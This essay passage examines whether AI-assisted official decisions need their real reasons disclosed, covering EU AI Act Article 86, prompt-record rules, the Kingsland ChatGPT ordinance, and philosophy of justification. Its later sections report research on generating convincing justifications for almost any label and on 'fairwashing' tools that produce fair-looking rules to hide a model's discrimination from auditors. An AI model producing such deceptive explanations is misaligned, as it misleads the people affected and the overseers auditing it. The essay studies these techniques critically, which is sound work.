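The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly fills this gap. Article 86 covers decisions that an organization makes "on the basis of" the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person makes the final decision. These systems include tools for assessing credit, screening job applicants and deciding on public benefits. People can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already give them this right.

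An explanation of the system's role comes close to answering whether its output affected the decision, but the organization writes that explanation itself. The Wisconsin judge who sentenced Eric Loomis said the risk score had made no difference, and an employer could say the same about a screening tool. If that were true, the decision might not be based on the system's output, and Article 86 might not apply. An applicant who doubted the employer's claim would need evidence from inside the organization.

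Article 86 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main rules for the listed high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed rules, so its original date arguably still stands. But the right covers only systems classified as high-risk, and the classification rules are among those postponed, so in practice people probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

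### Are prompts public records?

All these rules depend on evidence of how a decision came about. In the census case, that evidence was mostly emails and testimony. When officials use a chatbot, their prompts may be the most revealing evidence.

In August 2026 the US National Archives, which oversees federal records, told agencies that using AI doesn't automatically create a federal record. Under its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, prompts are likely to be records if someone saves them in an agency system and either shares them with colleagues or uses them for official purposes beyond "personal convenience." A log is probably a personal file if an employee keeps it only as a memory aid, shows it to nobody and doesn't use it to make decisions. Text stored on the servers of a service such as ChatGPT doesn't necessarily count as received by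 the agency. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, quotes the agency's view that no single approach fits every case.

One factor in the guidance is whether the agency relied on the material in making a decision. This is sensible for ordinary paperwork but circular for prompts, because an outsider needs the prompts to find out whether an official relied on the model, and the official's duty to keep them may depend on that reliance. Often, only the official who used the chatbot will be able to judge whether they relied on it. Some prompts that count as records can still be short-lived, because agencies may destroy certain intermediate records once they have produced the next version.

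Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI use. The National Archives has a fair point that nobody keeps every rough note, and requiring this would bury the useful prompts among thousands of requests to fix grammar. Logs from cities in Washington State mostly contained similarly routine requests, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). Staff used ChatGPT to format spreadsheets, summarize meetings and soften the tone of emails, though some also had it write criteria for evaluating contracts.

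State rules can be much broader. In North Carolina, prompts and answers are public records whenever an official uses a chatbot for work, according to UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) argues that the public should know what officials typed into chatbots for the same reason it should know who helped shape a policy. A State of Georgia presentation listed AI log retention as a topic for open discussion.

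### The Kingsland transcripts

Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people, nevertheless released the full history of his free ChatGPT account, with 1,974 sessions since November 2023. The reporter Steven Hsieh had sent more than 150 requests for chatbot transcripts to over 120 local governments in fall 2026. Some refused, and a few sent screenshots. Hsieh recounts the requests and Spell's response in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026).

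Spell had heard that a data center might come to Kingsland, which had no standards for one. In December 2025 he found rules proposed in another Georgia county and told ChatGPT to rewrite them for his city. It produced a draft in under a minute, which became the basis of an ordinance. ChatGPT wrote most of the ordinance's text, including the preamble and the standards for water and noise. Before the vote, one city council member praised the work and said, "I don't know who put it together." The council passed the ordinance 3–0, less than three months after the first draft.

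The transcripts let readers separate why Spell wanted an ordinance from how ChatGPT shaped it, which the finished ordinance alone does not. Spell wanted rules for data centers before he opened ChatGPT, so nothing it wrote in the preamble can have given him the idea. But its text did shape what the law required. *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) reports that the city's water superintendent did not recognize one of the fees and called another a mistake. The ordinance also reportedly referred to a zoning district that Kingsland doesn't have. The council later rescinded the ordinance.

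Spell says that a person reviews every ordinance. AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) contrasts this with chatbot sessions as short as three minutes before the text went on the council's agenda. Session length measures how long Spell spent with the chatbot, not how long anyone spent reading the draft, so the errors in the data center ordinance are better evidence of poor review. So is an anti-discrimination policy that the city passed four days after a single prompt, with only the contact details changed.

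Later, a landowner applied to rezone about 700 acres for a technology park, and residents protested. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Spell had not held a public hearing that state law required. While drafting an email reply to residents, he told the chatbot, "Reword this without sound like we broke the law." The prompt shows that he wanted to avoid giving that impression, which residents could not have learned from the finished email. It doesn't prove that he thought the city had broken the law, since someone who believed it had not might also worry about sounding guilty.

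If a federal official had typed the same words into a private account, those words might never have become a record. National Archives guidance excludes some uncirculated drafts and notes, and the official might have considered the request a matter of personal convenience. The finished email would be a record because the official sent it.

Even Spell's complete history covers only one person's part in the ordinance. The council members who voted for it did not know that ChatGPT had written most of it, and his account does not give their reasons.

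## Whether good reasons must be the real ones

If ChatGPT had made no mistakes in the Kingsland ordinance, the limit on noise near people's homes would be a sensible rule, and residents could see that by reading it. It isn't obvious why they should also care whether anyone on the council voted for it for the reasons in the preamble.

Someone who takes this view of decisions in general could argue as follows:

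1. A decision is justified if there are good enough reasons for it.
2. Whether reasons support a decision does not depend on what caused the decision.
3. So if the displayed reasons are sound, they justify the decision, whatever produced it.

If this argument for indifference works, there is nothing wrong with legitimation theater as long as the displayed reasons are good.

### The case for indifference

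Philosophers of science have long distinguished how an idea arose from whether it is right. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach called these the context of discovery and the context of justification. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing, when he pictured a snake biting its own tail. The dream is not evidence for or against the structure, which chemists accept because of experiments.

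Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, apply a related distinction to automated decisions. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, while a normative reason is one that really counts in favor of the act. In their example, a man gives blood because he suspects he has a disease and knows the blood service will test for it. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting other patients at risk.

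Some argue that people affected by automated decisions are entitled to normative reasons, meaning reasons that would justify the decision. A patient near the bottom of a kidney waiting list needs to know whether the order is fair, given how sick everyone is and how likely each transplant is to succeed. A description of the model's inner workings would not show whether the order is fair.

Babic and colleagues' main analogy is an appeals court. A judge who reviews a trial normally asks whether the stated reasons hold up, and doesn't investigate whether the trial judge, perhaps a former prosecutor, is too inclined to believe the police. Babic and colleagues add that people often don't know their own motives, which the card-trick experiments support. This may be the best argument for not caring whether the stated reasons are the real ones. If a decision were justified only when they were, nobody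 could be confident that many human decisions were justified.

The point is weaker for machines, because an auditor can change one fact in a file and run the model again. Babic and colleagues also defend only part of the argument for indifference. They doubt that anyone should automate justifications, and they concede that a misleading account is, to that extent, a worse justification. Two of them, Babic and Cohen (2023), had already attacked software that constructs explanations for opaque models after the fact, calling it "fool's gold" in *Algorithmic Explainability*. For Babic and colleagues, a justification is openly an argument that the decision is right. A bank that writes "we refused your application because your debts are too high" is also claiming that the debts led to the refusal.

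### A right decision and a proper one

Babic and colleagues admit an exception in a footnote. If an appeals judge learned that the trial judge had taken a bribe, the bribe would matter, however good the written opinion was. They call the case extreme, but it reveals a gap in the first premise. Even if the bribed judge's opinion is flawless and the winner deserves to win, the loser has a complaint, because the loser was entitled to a judge who would have ruled the other way if the evidence had pointed the other way. The loser would have the same complaint if the judge had decided by tossing a coin.

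Calling a decision "justified" can therefore mean that it is right or that the people responsible made it properly, and good reasons establish only that it is right. Philosophers make a similar distinction about beliefs. A juror who has heard overwhelming evidence has good grounds to believe the defendant is guilty, but if she believes it because of his tattoos, her belief is not based on those grounds.

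Someone who thinks the stated reasons need not be the real ones could make the narrower claim that good reasons show a decision to be right, which is what most people care about. This is often true. Someone whose benefit claim was correctly approved has little reason to ask what actually led the official to approve it. But people who have been refused something usually need the reasons for more than showing that the decision was right.

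### Answering a reason that decided nothing

Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a loan, citing her debts, and she sends proof that she repaid them last year. If her debts were the real reason, the bank has to reconsider. But if the bank refused her because its head office had stopped lending in her town, the refusal stands whatever she proves about her debts, and she has used up her appeal on them.

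Defenders of indifference can answer that once she refutes the stated reason, the bank should withdraw the refusal because it has lost its stated justification. Her reply would then count even though the reason did not cause the refusal, provided someone could make the bank comply.

But the bank can send a second letter with a new reason, and anyone who thinks reasons need not be the real ones has no ground for objecting, since the new reason may be good. In *Chenery*, the Securities and Exchange Commission refused the managers a second time on different grounds, and a language model makes a second set of grounds very easy to produce. For a right to reply to work, the bank must therefore either give its real reasons or be held by a rule to the reasons it gave first.

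A bank can also choose which true explanation to give. In an example from *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023), a bank favors one demographic group without good cause. It could tell a rejected applicant that he would have received the loan as a member of that group. Instead it tells him that he would have received it with twice the income, which deprives him of the chance to contest the discrimination. Doubling his income and rerunning the model could well produce an approval, so the explanation might pass a test. It would still hide that members of the favored group got loans with his current income. The EU's top court has suggested that what-if explanations might be enough, but they are open to this kind of selection.

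People also use reasons to plan. The woman with the repaid debts might have spent a year paying them off because of an earlier refusal letter, and then been refused again. Reasons that did not decide one case are a poor guide to the next, even when they match most outcomes. If the bank avoids lending in a town where most people have large debts, "large debts" will correctly predict most refusals there, but a resident who pays off her debts without moving away will still be refused.

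Babic and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They imagine a hospital that treats the sickest patients in a flu outbreak, notices that this has led to a racial imbalance, and switches to treating the poorest. The final totals might look balanced, and the hospital could defend either rule, but Babic and colleagues still think the hospital should disclose the switch and give a reason for it.

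### What a convincing argument is worth

The second premise is the hardest to deny. A proof can be valid even if its author guessed the result first. But a reader can ignore how an argument was produced only after checking all of it against everything relevant. Most people who get an official letter can judge only whether it sounds convincing. For them, the letter is evidence that the decision was right, and it is weaker evidence the more easily the office could have written an equally convincing letter for a wrong decision.

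Suppose 70 percent of an office's decisions are right, and its language model can write convincing reasons for 95 percent of the right ones and 90 percent of the wrong ones. In 1,000 decisions, that gives:

| | Right decisions | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing reasons | 665 | 270 |
| No convincing reasons | 35 | 30 |

Of the 935 decisions with convincing reasons, 665 are right, or 71.1 percent. A reader who knew only the office's record would have said 70 percent, so the argument has added about one point. The same calculation in odds shows why:

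odds after reading = odds before × (share of right decisions with convincing reasons ÷ share of wrong decisions with them)

Here the ratio in parentheses is 95/90, or about 1.06. If it were exactly 1, the argument would give no information about whether the decision is right. If the writer could make a convincing case for only 30 percent of the wrong decisions, a convincing argument would raise the chance that the decision is right to 88 percent. A judge's opinion is good evidence for the same reason if wrong decisions often "won't write," meaning that the judge can't write a convincing opinion for them.

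A failure to convince is more informative in this example, because the chance that the decision is right then falls to 35 in 65, or 54 percent. But the reasons fail to convince in only 65 of the 1,000 cases.

The 95 and 90 percent figures are invented, but Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, provide real data for a similar calculation. They used records of 6,172 people in Florida whom COMPAS, the risk assessment tool from the Loomis case, had scored. They set aside 1,235 people, labeled each as high or low risk, and searched the other records for a statistic to defend the label. A justification could mention at most two facts about the person's charge or criminal history. It also had to be true, meaning that people who shared those facts had reoffended significantly more or less often than everyone else in the records.

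They then tried to defend four very different ways of labeling people:

| Basis for the labels | Labels with a usable justification |
|---|---|
| COMPAS scores | 91.5% |
| Whether the person in fact reoffended | 91.7% |
| Race alone | 88.2% |
| Chance | 83.2% |

For 68.5 percent of the people, a usable justification existed for either label. The method searched every combination of facts and showed the recipient only one that fitted the label. The recipient could confirm the statistic but wouldn't know how many other combinations the search had tried.

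Their counts also show that having a justification says little about whether a label is correct. A justification was available for 91.7 percent of correct labels and, by subtraction, for 76.8 percent of the opposite, incorrect ones. If an office is right 70 percent of the time, the labels it can justify would be correct about 74 percent of the time, assuming its mistakes are spread evenly over easy and hard cases. A language model would probably be even better at defending mistakes, because it isn't limited to two facts and a statistic.

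Zhou and Joachims ran simulations and didn't test whether anyone found these justifications persuasive. Other experiments suggest that explanations can persuade people without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The simulation also undermines the third step of the argument for indifference. Every justification was true, yet some defended a label that the person's later conduct contradicted. The reasons shown can be sound and still omit stronger reasons on the other side. A writer who knows the result in advance can skip those stronger reasons, which anyone honestly weighing both sides would have to address.

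### Fairwashing

A company can use the same freedom to hide discrimination. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use that word for promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They wrote a program, LaundryML, that takes the decisions of an unfair model and searches for a short list of if-then rules that would have produced nearly the same decisions more fairly. It looks for lists that keep this total low:

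(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Disagreement is the share of decisions on which the rules and the model differ. Unfairness is the gap between two groups in how often they get the favorable prediction. The user sets β, the weight on looking fair, and λ, the penalty for long lists.

The researchers imagined a group of people demanding an explanation from a company. They tested one model that predicted which Americans earned more than $50,000, with people grouped by sex, and another that predicted reoffending, with people grouped by race.

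| Prediction | Gap in the real model | Gap in the displayed rules | Decisions the rules matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

The reoffending rules would be hard to defend before a careful auditor, because they give a different result from the model for a quarter of the people whose decisions they are supposed to explain. The company can answer complaints one at a time much more easily, since the rules then have to match only one decision. The income model rejected 2,634 women in parts of the data where women did noticeably worse than similar men. With the highest weight on looking fair, LaundryML found rules for each of these women that also rejected her but showed no gap between men and women among similar people.

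In the first study, the rules fitted new people slightly less well than the original complainants, which might have helped to expose the rules. But in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that such explanations can also fit a model's later decisions and carry over to other models. They conclude that fairwashing will be difficult to detect in practice.

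Babic and colleagues could fairly reply that this discredits false explanations but not justifications. They would judge a waiting list by its results. In their example, a kidney waiting list ranks fifty white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, ahead of fifty healthier Black patients in their twenties. It is hard to see what could justify that order, except perhaps a lottery, which they think would ordinarily be the wrong way to allocate organs.

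Zhou and Joachims also recommend looking at outcomes. Even with all the justifications, they found no clear threshold that separated the racist system from the others. They could best distinguish it by acting as auditors and writing their own justifications, this time allowing race as one of the facts. They measured how often other people who fitted the same justification had received the same label. This rose from 62 to 92 percent for the racist system, and from 67 to 69 percent for COMPAS. The comparison requires the decisions and the facts of each case, but no explanation from the decision-maker.

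This is a good defense of judging decisions on their merits, but it doesn't help the applicant, who has only one letter and no other cases to compare it with.

### Reasons that bind people who don't believe them

Insincere reasons can still restrain the people who give them. The political theorist Jon Elster developed this idea by studying the assemblies that wrote constitutions in Philadelphia in 1787 and in Paris from 1789 to 1791. People in these and later assemblies often wanted rules that suited their own group but argued for them in impartial terms. For example, Elster observes in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* that large parties that would gain from majority voting talk about stable government, while small parties that would gain from proportional voting talk about broad representation.

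Such arguments limit what a speaker can ask for. If the rich propose a tax cut for all the rich and nobody else, few people will believe it is meant to benefit everyone. Elster (2005), in *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, points out that the rich will do better with a proposal that also covers some poorer people and leaves out some of the rich. They get less than they wanted, and the result is usually fairer than open bargaining would have produced. A speaker who has publicly taken a stand on principle also finds it harder to back down. Elster calls this the "civilizing force of hypocrisy."

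One of Elster's examples shows how weak the restraint can be. In the 1920s Yale wanted to admit fewer Jewish students without announcing a quota, so it adopted a policy of geographic diversity. The policy worked against Jewish applicants because many of them lived in the Northeast. Unlike an open quota, it could also help a Jewish applicant from Milwaukee or hurt a Protestant from Hoboken, New Jersey. The stated reason therefore restrained Yale, but it also gave the university a respectable way to discriminate.

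When a large group makes a decision, there may be no single real reason for it. When Italy's Constituent Assembly debated marriage after the Second World War, the Christian Democrats wanted the constitution to make it indissoluble, and the left refused. Damele's *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates* describes a compromise that called the family a "natural society," which each side could interpret in its own way. The two sides agreed on wording that applied to everyone without agreeing on the reasons for it. Much ordinary legislation is probably like this, and perhaps the vote in Kingsland was too.

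Anyone can also check a public reason on its merits without knowing who believed it. A false claim about a drug trial is just as dangerous when the official making it is sincere. Markovits argues in *The Politics of Sincerity* that looking for sincere politicians distracts voters from more important matters, such as whether a statement is true and what it implies ethically.

Reasons bind an organization only if someone can hold it to them. The delegates in Paris spoke in front of noisy spectators who could remember what they had said. A bank, by contrast, writes to one applicant at a time, and a model can generate a different reason for each. Elster notes that speakers can use impartial arguments inconsistently and still persuade the undecided. This constraint also depends on some people really caring about principles, because self-serving appeals to the public interest are "parasitic on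 genuine appeals."

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) how an organization can display good procedures without letting them interfere with its work. Schools, hospitals and companies adopt plans, job titles and evaluations partly because outsiders expect them and reward organizations that have them. Following them all strictly could disrupt the work, so organizations keep them separate from daily practice, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Staff rely on their own judgment, and managers avoid inspecting the work closely enough to expose how it differs from the official procedures. People can take part in this without cynicism because they assume in good faith that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly.

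An agency could treat machine-written reasons the same way, with one office producing careful arguments while another decides on other grounds. Unlike Elster's hypocrites, who have to give something up to make their arguments credible, a decoupled organization gives up nothing. To find out which description fits an agency, an outsider could look for cases where its published reasons forced it to do something it didn't want to do.

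### When the real reasons are needed

Good reasons don't have to be the real ones when the only question is whether an outcome should stand and someone competent can check the reasons against all the evidence. The same is true for a general rule, as long as the organization publishes it and follows it, because people can then plan around the rule.

Judging a whole system may not require reasons at all. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) points out that evidence of overall performance can justify or condemn a system without an explanation of any particular decision. Babic and colleagues make a similar point about acetaminophen, which people trust although scientists don't fully understand how it relieves pain. But such evidence can't assign blame for a particular decision, as the 2017 paper adds, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time may have been wrong about the person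 who is complaining.

Assigning blame for a decision usually requires knowing the real reasons for it, because an official who misread a file and one who acted from prejudice may give the same written explanation. Finding that race or religion decided a particular case also requires knowing the real reasons, although comparisons across many cases can show that a system discriminates. Applicants who want to appeal or plan need the real reasons too, unless some rule holds the decision-maker to the stated ones.

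*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* argues that people who want to repair a system also need the real reasons for its decisions. For example, a bank might see that its refusal letters keep mentioning debts and change how its model weighs debt. If postcodes were driving the refusals, that change would not address the cause.

In some areas, developers can avoid the problem by making the displayed reasons produce the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that checks whether patients qualify for clinical trials. A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of logical conditions, derives the decision and records each step. The system also lists its assumptions, which a person can override, and what would reverse the result. For example, a patient rejected over an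 old blood test could get a new test and have the system run the case again.

The derivation can't show that the medical record is accurate or that the trial's criteria are fair, and many decisions don't reduce to logical conditions. An office that makes such decisions with an ordinary language model could at least label the model's explanation as an argument for the decision, not a record of how the model reached it. Applicants would then know not to rely on refuting it in an appeal.
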